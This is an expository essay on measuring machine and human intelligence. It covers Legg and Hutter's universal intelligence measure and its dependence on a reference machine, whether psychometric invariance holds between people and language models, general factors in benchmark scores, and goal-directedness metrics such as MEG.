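An agent is anything that receives information and chooses actions, and an environment is whatever the agent interacts with, such as a maze or a game. After each action, the agent receives an observation and a numerical reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are biased, a capable agent eventually notices and changes its guess.

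An agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent |
| μ | One environment |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward the agent can expect in that environment, between 0 and 1 |
| K(μ) | The Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it on the reference machine |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The weight of the environment, which halves with each extra bit |
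| Σ | The sum over all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| Υ(π) | The agent's score |

Legg and Hutter limited total reward so that their formula would not need an adjustable setting for how much less later rewards count than earlier ones. Researchers often use such a setting, but they have to choose its value, and that choice affects how far ahead the agent plans. If each step counts for 95 per cent of the one before, the agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 steps ahead.

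The weights are necessary because infinitely many environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 is using this principle. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers but gives 58 as the fifth, which would be marked wrong on an intelligence test.

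Legg and Hutter considered the measure universal because it covers every computable environment and refers to no species, culture or set of senses. All known general models of computation can compute the same things, so computation seemed a neutral basis. The score also doesn't depend on what goes on inside the agent, so a recurrent network and its feedforward copy, which were a problem for Φ, get the same score if they behave the same way. Legg and Hutter accept that even a gigantic table of stored answers would be intelligent if it did well in enough environments.

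The formula also ranks some simple cases plausibly. The chess computer Deep Blue scores below a basic program that records which actions have led to reward, because Deep Blue can play only chess. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, scores highest. It considers every computable environment it might be in and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI or calculate Υ exactly, because Kolmogorov complexity isn't computable. Legg and Hutter didn't know where people would rank, and thought some learning algorithms might do comparatively well against people.

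### Two machines, two rankings

Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a card game. Agent A earns the full reward of 1 in the maze and nothing in the card game, and agent B does the opposite. On one reference machine, the shortest program for the maze is 1 bit long and the shortest for the card game is 3 bits long. On another machine, the lengths are reversed.

| Reference machine | Weight of the maze | Weight of the card game | Score of A | Score of B |
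|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Second | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

Υ, Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence, can rate agent A four times as intelligent as agent B on one reference machine and a quarter as intelligent on another, although neither agent has changed its behaviour. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a different reference machine could change how agents compare. This is a worse problem than the disagreement between mercury and alcohol thermometers, which give different readings for two warm baths but agree on which is hotter. Without a fixed reference machine, Υ doesn't even rank agents the way the Mohs scale ranks minerals by hardness.

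### Why the invariance theorem doesn't help

Kolmogorov complexity itself has some protection against the choice of machine. Any universal machine can simulate any other with the right program. If that program has c bits, putting it in front of a program written for the first machine lets the second machine run it. The shortest program on the second machine is therefore at most c bits longer than on the first. The same reasoning works in the other direction. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the resulting invariance theorem in this form:

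K₁(x) − c ≤ K₂(x) ≤ K₁(x) + c,

with the same c for every string x. If a string's shortest program has a million bits, a difference of 1,000 bits is only 0.1 per cent. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), specialists therefore treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant, and prove only theorems that are true for all universal machines.

The maze and the card game satisfy the theorem with c = 2. But Υ weights each environment by 2 raised to the negative of its complexity, so 2 extra bits divide the weight by 4. A difference of 10 bits can change the weight by a factor of 1,024, and a difference of 100 bits by a factor of more than 10³⁰. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a guarantee that a score won't fall by more than a factor of 10³⁰ is useless.

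The constant can also be enormous. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller takes a string of a million coin tosses, which almost certainly has no short program on an ordinary machine. He defines a second machine that prints this string when its input is 0. If the input starts with 1, the machine drops the 1 and runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. The second machine is also universal, but the string's complexity on it is only 1 bit.

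Prediction is much less sensitive to the choice of reference machine. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of predicting the next symbol in a sequence, gives more weight to shorter programs that fit the data so far. Changing the reference machine changes the limit on the number of mistakes by only a constant, which matters little in a long sequence. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) derives a similar guarantee for trained predictors that only approximate the ideal.

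A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, so the data can correct a bad starting assumption. But an agent that seeks reward sees only the results of the actions it takes. If its starting assumptions wrongly make a harmless action look disastrous, it may never try that action and so never correct the mistake.

### Heaven, hell and the ideal agent

Leike and Hutter (2015) help show how serious the problem is in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They describe an environment in which the agent's first action leads either to "heaven", where the agent receives the full reward at every step for ever, or to "hell", where it never receives any. They then give this environment 99.9 per cent of the total weight. An agent's score now depends almost entirely on its first action, and is above 0.999 if that action leads to heaven and below 0.001 if it leads to hell.

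One suitable reference machine simulates the heaven-or-hell environment unless its program starts with ten zeros, in which case it runs the rest of the program as an ordinary machine would. Leike and Hutter allow an environment's weight to be the chance that random bits produce it, which is closely related to 2^(−K). One random program in 1,024 starts with ten zeros, so heaven-or-hell gets slightly more than 99.9 per cent of the weight. Every ordinary program still works on this machine if ten zeros are added to the front. This makes each program only ten bits longer, so the two machines are very similar by the standard of the invariance theorem.

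AIXI can fail this kind of test completely. Each version of AIXI uses a particular reference machine to weigh the environments it might be in, and those weights determine its first action. Leike and Hutter construct a second machine for the scoring, which gives most of the weight to an environment where that first action leads to no reward from then on and every other action leads to maximum reward. They prove that AIXI's score can come as close to zero as they like, while any agent that starts differently scores close to 1. A version of AIXI that used the second machine would get the top score, but only because it would weigh environments the same way the test does.

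They also prove that any computable policy (a rule for choosing actions that a computer could follow) can score arbitrarily close to the maximum with a suitable choice of reference machine. For example, if doing nothing at the first step of the heaven-or-hell environment leads to heaven, an agent that never does anything scores above 0.999.

Leike and Hutter's own proof uses a subtler environment, which behaves normally while the agent follows a chosen policy but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. If AIXI's reference machine gives this environment enough weight, AIXI keeps to the policy as long as it expects more than a tiny reward from doing so. While it does so, it never finds out whether the punishment is real. If the task is to predict a string of 0s and 1s and the policy gets only every third digit right, AIXI would be right a third of the time, while random guessing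 would be right half the time.

### The search for a natural machine

Nobody would choose these reference machines in practice, so one reply is to allow only natural ones. Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the machine's complexity and expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents.

Müller tried to define "natural" precisely. His machine with the stored coin tosses needs only one bit to simulate the ordinary machine, while the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to simulate his. Perhaps natural machines are the ones that others can easily simulate. Müller imagined a random walk among all universal machines, in which random input bits determine which machine the current one simulates next. If the walk spent a stable share of its time at each machine in the long run, that share could measure how natural the machine is.

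Müller studied a random walk in which each step moves from one machine to another that it simulates, and proved that the walk has no stable distribution over machines. Some machines form an endless chain in which each is more likely to simulate the next than the one before it was, so the walk can enter the chain and never return. Müller compares these machines to a computer virus. He also points out that systematically swapping a machine's outputs, as if renaming the objects that the strings describe, produces an equally good computer that gives the strings different complexities. Müller argues that this ambiguity would remain in any other attempt to remove the dependence on a machine.

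Averaging over reference machines doesn't remove the choice either, because someone still has to choose the weights. In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) gives every universal machine some weight and combines their predictions. He proves that this yields exactly the same class of predictors as using one machine at a time. The choice of weights can introduce the same bias as the choice of a single machine.

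Researchers could instead agree on one machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) considers a "Schelling point" machine, one that people settle on because it stands out, while each person still writes programs in their preferred language. Different laboratories could then get the same scores. But their agreement wouldn't show that the machine gives mazes and card games the right weights, just as agreeing on alcohol thermometers wouldn't have shown that alcohol expands evenly.

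### A test on one simple machine

Another reply is that the problem may be small in practice. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tested this with BF, a programming language with only eight symbols. They generated random programs and used each as an environment. Long programs come up less often, so they get less weight without any need to calculate complexities. They discarded programs that ran for too long, and ran each remaining program both with its original rewards and with them reversed, so that random behaviour would score zero on average.

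"An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure" compared an agent that acts at random, one that tracks the average reward for each action, three versions of the standard learning method Q-learning, and MC-AIXI, a practical approximation to AIXI. Most agents were tested on 10,000 sampled programs. When each trial lasted 100,000 steps, the agents ranked in the expected order, with MC-AIXI first. In shorter trials MC-AIXI no longer ranked first because it learns slowly, so the ranking also depends on how much time the agents get.

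The results stayed much the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols on the machine's tape or the order in which it wrote rewards and observations. Like Regnault's comparison of similar thermometers, this shows that some details don't matter, but not what would happen on a very different machine. Legg and Veness expect a machine based on the programming language Lisp to give more weight to environments with list-like structures, and one based on Prolog to give more weight to those with logical rules. They tried only one type of machine and called the result a single data point.

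The agents were also all learning programs, and some were extensions of others, so ranking them sensibly is a modest success. Comparing a program with a person is harder. Legg and Veness describe another team's test in which people did no better than simple Q-learning, and suspect that the test's random patterns suited algorithms better than people. If they are right, the result depended on which environments the team chose. In the formula for Υ, the reference machine determines the choice of environments.

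The C-test, an earlier test by José Hernández-Orallo, reduces the dependence on the reference machine by using only questions with one answer that is much simpler than the alternatives. A moderate change of machine shouldn't alter which answer is correct. In one question, the test-taker continues the sequence a, d, g, j, and the answer is m. According to Legg and Hutter, the test gave sensible results for people. But it measures only how well someone finds patterns, and leaves out exploring an environment and acting in it.

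### Whether simple environments should count most

Even when people agree on a reference machine, the formula gives simple environments most of the weight. Alexander (2019) objects in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine the score, although almost all environments are more complex. An agent could therefore be excellent at complex tasks and still score poorly.

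How concentrated the weight is in practice depends on the machine. Almost 40 per cent of the usable programs that Legg and Veness generated had ten symbols or fewer, but a significant share had 20 or more. They found many of the environments incomprehensible once the programs reached 30 symbols. These figures don't refute Alexander, because a long program may have a much shorter equivalent.

Alexander proposes an election instead. Each environment votes for whichever of two agents earned more reward in it, so simple environments get no extra weight. There are infinitely many voters, so the election needs a rule for which sets of environments are large enough to win. Alexander shows that consistent rules exist, but different rules can elect different agents. No one can write down an explicit example of such a rule unless it lets a single environment decide every election. A single environment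 would be a bad test, since an agent that blindly repeated another agent's moves would earn the same reward there. Leike and Hutter's heaven-or-hell machine comes close to letting one environment decide.

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the economists Dominitz and Manski welcome judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be real, and they note that people disagree about what "simple" means. Legg and Hutter can correctly reply that some environments must count more than others, since infinitely many can't all have equal weight, but this doesn't justify the particular weights they chose.

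Dominitz and Manski prefer to start from decision theory, which first eliminates any option that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. This works when the set of possible situations is limited, but Leike and Hutter proved that it eliminates no agent when the set includes every computable environment. Whenever one agent seems to outdo another, some environment rewards the second agent's behavior and punishes the first's. Any ranking of agents across all computable environments therefore comes from the weights, so the lack of a good argument for them is a serious problem.

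### Prediction as an alternative

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, objects to using rewards to compare people with AI systems. In a puzzle game, an AI agent may pursue only the score, while a person gives up some points to play in a more enjoyable way. The person's lower score would then partly reflect different goals. Chen also considers success in many environments too broad a definition of intelligence, because tardigrades survive extreme cold and pressure without seeming intelligent.

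Chen considers prediction a better basis for defining intelligence, but not enough by itself. Two people may both predict rain, but only one may take an umbrella, and a weather-forecasting system predicts rain without acting on it. He therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from the prediction.

The first half of this definition has an advantage over Υ, because the choice of reference machine matters less for prediction as data accumulate. The second half brings back much of the difficulty, since someone has to decide what counts as a benefit to a person, an insect or a language model, and how to weight benefits in different situations. Separating the two abilities, as Chen does, is still useful because a test could report a score for each.

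### One capacity or many

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) traces such disputes to two views of what intelligence is. Realists think it is a single capacity that scientists can discover and use to rank all kinds of systems. Pluralists think there are many capacities, each tied to a particular kind of agent and environment, and that ranking them on one scale is impossible or meaningless. The paper uses Legg and Hutter's formula as an example of realism, because adding up rewards from different environments assumes that those rewards are comparable.

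Desert ants find their way home by tracking the distance and direction they have travelled. This works well on open ground but would fail badly in a forest, where landmarks are more useful. Realists argue that ants and people solve the same abstract problem, finding a good path under uncertainty, in different ways. Pluralists answer that the shared problem exists only in the researcher's description.

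When larger models improve on many tests at once, realists see progress in a general ability, while pluralists see better performance on the tests people chose. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) question whether even humans are truly general and argue that AI should aim for specialised abilities instead.

A pluralist would expect the dependence on a reference machine, but it doesn't prove pluralism. In 1840, temperature scales also depended on a choice of material, and Thomson later found a definition that didn't. A realist can hope for a similar discovery about intelligence, although Müller's results suggest that it won't come from the theory of computation alone. Pluralism has problems too. Oldenburg and colleagues point out that if every successful way of coping with an environment counts as intelligence, every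 surviving species has it, and calling a species intelligent explains very little. It also becomes hard to judge how dangerous an AI system is if nobody can compare its abilities with anything familiar.

People can hold a position in between, for example by believing in a single underlying capacity while using separate tests for each field. Legg and Veness mention another possibility, building a complex reference machine that resembles the real world so that each challenge gets a weight close to its actual likelihood. Researchers could then check the weights against evidence about which problems agents face. The resulting score would measure how well an agent copes with this world, but different circumstances would still require different weights.

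## Whether a test score means the same for people and language models

Giving people and AI systems the same exam is a simpler way to compare them than Legg and Hutter's score, which adds up rewards over every computable environment. If a person and a language model each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, we can conclude that they are equally able only if the questions work the same way for both. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance, and they face the same problem when they compare people from different countries. A test has measurement invariance if test-takers with equal amounts of the property have the same expected score, whichever group they belong to.

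### Equal ability, unequal scores

Suppose two classes are equally good at arithmetic, and a teacher gives them ten plain sums and ten word problems about cricket. Every pupil has a 70 per cent chance of getting each plain sum right. Pupils in the first class play cricket and have the same chance on the word problems. Pupils in the second class don't know that an over has six balls, so their chance on the word problems is 50 per cent. Pupils in the first class should average 7 + 7 = 14 correct answers and pupils in the second 7 + 5 = 12, even though the two classes are equally good at arithmetic.

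The teacher could find the fault by taking pupils from the two classes who scored the same on the plain sums and comparing their answers to the cricket problems. Psychologists call such a difference differential item functioning. But this method only works if the teacher already knows that some of the questions are fair. If all twenty questions were about cricket, the classes would average 14 and 10, and the teacher couldn't tell from the scores alone whether arithmetic or cricket was the reason. It is hard to identify questions that are fair to both people and language models. A model may have seen a factual question during training, and a question with a picture also tests its vision.

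Even when only language models take a test, its questions can become harder or easier in another language. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares how hard language models find the same questions in English and in other languages. On average, 48.3 per cent of the questions in a set of school mathematics problems changed significantly in difficulty, as did 31.8 per cent in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. For Swahili, the MMLU figure was 69 per cent. Across both tests, the average shift in difficulty would change a model's chance of answering correctly by about 22 percentage points on a question it would otherwise have a 50 per cent chance of getting right.

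### Three levels of invariance

Psychologists usually test for invariance in stages. They assume that a person's score on a question or group of questions follows

score = τ + λ × ability + error.

The loading, λ, is how much the score rises with each unit of ability. The intercept, τ, is the expected score at the zero point of the ability scale.

| Level | What has to match between groups | What researchers can then compare |
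|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong together | The general structure of the abilities |
| Metric | The loadings as well | The size of differences within each group |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | The average ability of the groups |

The cricket test fails at the third level, scalar invariance, because the word problems have a lower intercept in the second class. Celsius and Kelvin thermometers differ in a similar way. Their degrees are the same size, so both show the same rise when a bath warms, but their readings for the same bath differ by about 273. Claiming that a model is more intelligent than the average person requires scalar invariance.

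### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. Later researchers found the same pattern in almost every set of mental tests, from vocabulary to mental rotation. Factor analysis, a method for explaining many correlations with a few underlying quantities, typically yields one general factor, g, which accounts for around 40 to 50 per cent of the differences between people's scores.

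Spearman thought g, the general factor in test scores, was a real capacity. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that the correlations between tests could arise without one. If there were a thousand small, independent abilities and each test drew on a random half of them, any two tests would share about 250 of the 500 abilities each uses, and their scores would have a correlation of about 0.5. Factor analysis would then find a strong general factor, even though no single ability was used in all the tests.

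The factor that a factor analysis finds also depends on who takes the tests. Among children aged 2 to 12, vocabulary, running speed and shoe size all rise together, so the analysis would find one strong factor, age, which would nearly vanish in a group of ten-year-olds.

### One factor in language models

Language models show a stronger general factor than people do. Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed 591 models and found that a general factor explained 65.6 per cent of the variation in benchmark scores, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 per cent for 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90 per cent, but for only 19 models on five benchmarks. The choice of benchmarks also matters. Those five did not include a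 sixth, on difficult general knowledge, which had a correlation of just 0.04 with a test of writing code.

The large shares may arise simply because these samples mix models of very different power, much as a school mixes children of different ages. Bigger models with more training tend to be better at everything. An earlier study of 29 models, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* also reviews, found several related abilities instead of one. The largest, comprehension, had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of model size.

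Finding a general factor in people and another in models doesn't establish that the two are the same. To check, researchers would have to give both groups the same tests and compare the factor loadings. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) claims that the two factors have nothing in common, because the human one reflects shared brain resources and genes while the artificial one reflects training data and architecture. The paper presents this as a theorem but only lists the supposed causes instead of deriving the result. Different causes are plausible, but they wouldn't rule out similar loadings, just as copper and air can have the same temperature even though the formulas for it differ.

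### What a single score is good for

A single score can be useful even if it corresponds to no capacity inside the model. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the average benchmark had a loading of 0.81 on the general factor. Squaring that gives about 0.66, so the general score accounts for about two thirds of the variance between models on a typical benchmark. Knowing a model's general score therefore reduces the typical error in predicting its benchmark result by around 40 per cent, which may be enough for a company choosing between models.

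The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The highest score has risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Combining unrelated tests would be unlikely to produce such a regular trend, but the trend doesn't show how well the index predicts performance on other work.

Epoch's staff have come closer to testing prediction by giving models tasks from their own jobs, such as designing charts and planning research. They grade the results against the criteria a human employee would have to meet, and a score of 100 per cent means that a model could take over the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 65 per cent. The index had also placed them close together, at 164 and 166.

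A model at the top of the index may still be unable to take over such work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on Epoch's own tasks. None of the six, including the two with the highest index scores, met the standard for employees.

Models with similar total scores can also have different strengths. Lee calculated separate scores by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* and found that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, they ranked it first overall on 206 professional tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, but found it weak at software engineering.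 Both comparisons involve only language models, which are trained in similar ways. There is less reason to expect a total score to predict the same things for a person and a model than for two models.

### When models fill in personality questionnaires

Many direct tests of invariance use personality questionnaires, because large sets of human answers are available. Psychologists often describe personality with the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. People's answers to a good questionnaire fall into five corresponding groups.

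Dorner and colleagues gave such a questionnaire to three language models in 2023. According to *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), the models' answers did not fall into the five groups. The human five-factor model fitted the answers far below the accepted standard on two common measures, the comparative fit index and the root mean square error of approximation, so the questionnaire failed at the configural level. Yet Cronbach's alpha, a popular measure of how consistently answers to related questions vary together, looked acceptable, so a researcher who checked only alpha would have missed the failure.

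Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, found a reason why models can look consistent. Personality questionnaires often contain statements in both directions. Agreement with "I worry about things" indicates high neuroticism, and agreement with "I keep my cool" indicates low neuroticism. A respondent who tends to agree with anything will agree with both. On a scale from 1 to 5, let F be the average answer to the first kind of statement and R the average answer to the opposite kind. Then

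trait = 3 + (F − R) / 2

bias = (F + R) / 2 − 3.

| Respondent | F | R | Trait | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A worrier | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| An agreeable answerer | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

A questionnaire made up only of statements like the first would give both respondents a 4 for neuroticism.

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item questionnaire to 56 models and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. Among people, raw answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items were strongly negatively correlated for all five traits (−0.69 to −0.82), as expected if people respond to the content. Among models, the correlations were positive (0.61 to 0.81). Meyer and colleagues attribute 81 to 90 per cent of the differences between models to bias, compared with 9 to 16 per cent of the differences between people. Five models gave the same number for every item.

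Most of these models were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, so the result may overstate the problem for the best systems. The ten proprietary models were less biased. Their bias matched the typical person's on two traits and was about twice as large on two others. Ten models are too few to establish how far the problem will shrink as models improve.

Other results also suggest that models' questionnaire answers differ from one another in different ways than people's do. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), 50 models answered 45 human questionnaires, and a single component accounted for 47.1 per cent of the variance between the models. This could come from a shared habit of answering or from a real disposition that training strengthens in some models more than others.

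Models reproduce the human factor structure better when they imitate a particular person. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), models received information about real people and answered a Big Five questionnaire as those people might. Configural invariance often held, though sometimes only after the researchers removed a few items. This supports using models to simulate survey respondents, but it is weaker evidence about a model's own traits, because the structure may come from the people it imitates.

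Some researchers think these invariance tests are too strict. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) points out that even human groups often fail them, and rejects invariance as a sign of how capable a model is. *GYROval* (2026) describes a well-known index of emancipative values in which only the questions about choices such as abortion are invariant across countries. The index's creator, Christian Welzel, rejects strict invariance as a requirement, while critics reply that violations distort the conclusions of comparative studies. Even if Swedes and Nigerians are hard to compare, that doesn't justify comparing either with a language model. But the 2025 paper is right that invariance doesn't measure capability, since a model could be very capable even if a human questionnaire told us nothing about it.

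### Questions that are easy for people

A habit of agreeing matters less on ability tests because the questions have right answers. But the order of the questions by difficulty can still differ between people and models. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reviews studies in which models preserve much of the human order, though how much varies widely by subject and test.

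The differences are greatest on tasks that people hardly notice doing. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to be right across repeated tries and closely related versions of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped far less with it than with text.

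Part of the drop follows from arithmetic, because a system that is right 97 per cent of the time and makes its mistakes at random gets four questions in a row right only about 89 per cent of the time. People make slips too, so a fair comparison would score them by the same rule.

Kelly and colleagues also chose their questions in a way that favours people. They kept a starting question only if reviewers judged it easy for people and at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. This is a sensible way to find models' weaknesses, but it selects questions on which people have an advantage. Selecting ten-digit multiplications in the same way could give the opposite result. *HumanSightBench* (2026) avoids this problem by establishing, without regard to model performance, that people can solve its questions. Models still show consistent weaknesses on its 2,876 questions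 about what is visible in an image, so selection can't be the whole explanation.

A person who can answer hard questions can probably answer easy ones too, so an examiner who learns that someone can prove a new theorem doesn't check whether they can count a few objects. Language models have contributed to formal proofs of famous conjectures and still miscount, so an examiner has to test them on both hard and easy questions.

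### Intelligence as a percentage

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) proposes a test of how close an AI system is to general intelligence, which it defines as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper bases the test on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, which psychologists developed from factor analyses of human test scores. The model places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and many narrow skills below those.

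The proposal has ten parts, each worth 10 per cent, including knowledge, mathematics, working memory, long-term memory storage, vision and speed. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent in total and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics, but it got none in long-term memory storage because it couldn't keep learning from experience as people do. The separate scores are informative, and basing the list on human abilities makes it harder to leave out an ability that AI developers neglect.

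The total is harder to justify. Factor analysis of human scores supports the grouping of abilities in people, but the equal weights were a choice. Adding the scores also lets a strength make up for a missing ability. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score 90 per cent and still be seriously impaired by a kind of amnesia. If they had multiplied the ten scores and taken the tenth root, GPT-5's single zero would have reduced its total from 57 per cent to zero. A reader commenting on the article by Hong and colleagues cites a less severe method that still penalises uneven results and gives GPT-5 about 24 per cent.

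Human tests can also be too easy to distinguish one language model from another. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* reports that eight models all got perfect scores on a 50-question test of acquired knowledge, and calculates a probability of about 1 in 10¹²⁰ that this would happen by chance. The calculation assumes that the models were guessing. A simpler explanation is that they all knew the answers.

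In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose measuring generality, which they define through performance across a range of tasks. They object to the idea that a test must measure a hidden quantity called intelligence. They also want to know how success changes with difficulty, because a system that fails only on trivial tasks and one that fails only on the hardest can have the same average score.

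Dhar and colleagues' approach avoids having to prove that people and models share a general factor, but someone still has to choose the tasks and rank them by difficulty. They tie difficulty to the resources needed to solve a task, which depend on the solver. For example, a person can count mugs with almost no effort, while a computer needs very few resources for a long calculation. A model that looks erratic when tasks are ranked by their difficulty for people might decline smoothly as tasks get harder on a scale based on other models, and people might look erratic on that scale.

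## Measuring agency and goal-directedness

Agency differs from ability. A calculator is very good at long division, but nobody thinks it wants the answer. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) describes agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. Researchers want to measure it partly because many of the risks they associate with advanced AI come from systems that pursue goals.

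Nobody can see a goal directly, but the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. A chess computer's opponent can predict its moves far better by assuming that it is trying to win than by tracing currents through its circuits. Ascribing a goal to a rolling rock adds nothing, because we can already predict its path from gravity and the slope. This test does not depend on what a system is made of, so it could in principle apply to any kind of system.

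### From predictions to a score

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a formula called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Their main example is a mouse with a piece of cheese to its left or right, each with equal probability. The mouse moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Its score takes five steps to calculate:

1. List the variables, which here are the position of the cheese, the direction the mouse takes and whether it gets the cheese.
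2. Pick a decision and a possible goal. Here the decision is the direction, and the goal is worth +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.
3. For each level of success, find the most random behaviour that achieves it, so that the model assumes nothing about the mouse except the goal. The probability of each move is then proportional to e^(β × value), where β is 0 for a mouse that moves at random and grows as it chooses the better option more reliably.
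4. Choose the β that best predicts what the mouse does. Here it is about 0.69, which gives a probability of exactly 0.8.
5. Compare this model's predictions with those of a model that gives every option the same probability.

The comparison uses natural logarithms:

MEG = average of ln(probability of the chosen option) − ln(1 / number of options).

For the mouse, this is (0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. If the mouse always went towards the cheese, the model would predict every move with certainty, and the score would be 0 + 0.69 = 0.69. When a system makes several decisions, its score is the sum of the scores for each decision.

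| Probability of moving towards the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 |
| 0.6 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 0.69 |

The score has some sensible properties. Doubling the value of the cheese doesn't change the score, because β halves to compensate. A system also scores 0 for any goal that its actions can't affect.

### Long tasks and reliable failure

Suppose a thermostat decides 20 times whether to turn the heating on or off, and each decision has one best choice. If it always makes that choice, it scores 20 × 0.69 = 13.9, which is 20 times the score of the perfect mouse. A person who made the same 20 choices, all equally important, and got each right with probability 0.9 would score only about 7.4.

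MacDermott and colleagues explain that MEG measures the evidence for a goal, and that a longer task gives more opportunity to observe it. The thermostat's 20 choices are about a million times more likely if it is pursuing the right temperature than if it is choosing at random. For the mouse's single choice, the ratio is only 2. Similarly, 20 heads in a row are better evidence than one that a coin has two heads, but the extra tosses don't change the coin. MEG can therefore help to detect a goal, but a higher score doesn't mean that a system is more strongly directed towards it.

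The bottom row of the table shows a separate problem. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores the same as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this result, arguing that such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident. A student who gets every answer wrong in a long true-or-false test probably knows the answers. They add that anyone who prefers a negative score for failure can make MEG negative whenever a system does worse than chance.

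The score also depends on which goal the researchers test. In one experiment, a simulated agent crossed a grid with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blew it toward the cliff. When the goal was one square, the best policy scored 37.8. When the researchers widened the goal to three squares, the score fell to 16.8, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. A program then searched for the goal that best predicted the same behaviour, and the score rose to 33.6. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its path better.

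Researchers must also decide which kinds of goal to allow. If the allowed goals include taking exactly the actions a system takes, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation can get the maximum score. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say there would be little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text. A system's score may be misleadingly low if researchers overlook the goal it pursues. Two nearly identical systems can also get very different scores if a single different move at the start takes them into different surroundings.

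### Separating effort from ability

A low score can come from a lack of skill as well as from the lack of a goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two with a measure that compares what a system achieves with what it could achieve:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

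A score of 0 means the system performs at chance, 1 means it makes full use of its abilities, and a negative score means it does worse than chance. Longer tasks no longer raise the upper limit.

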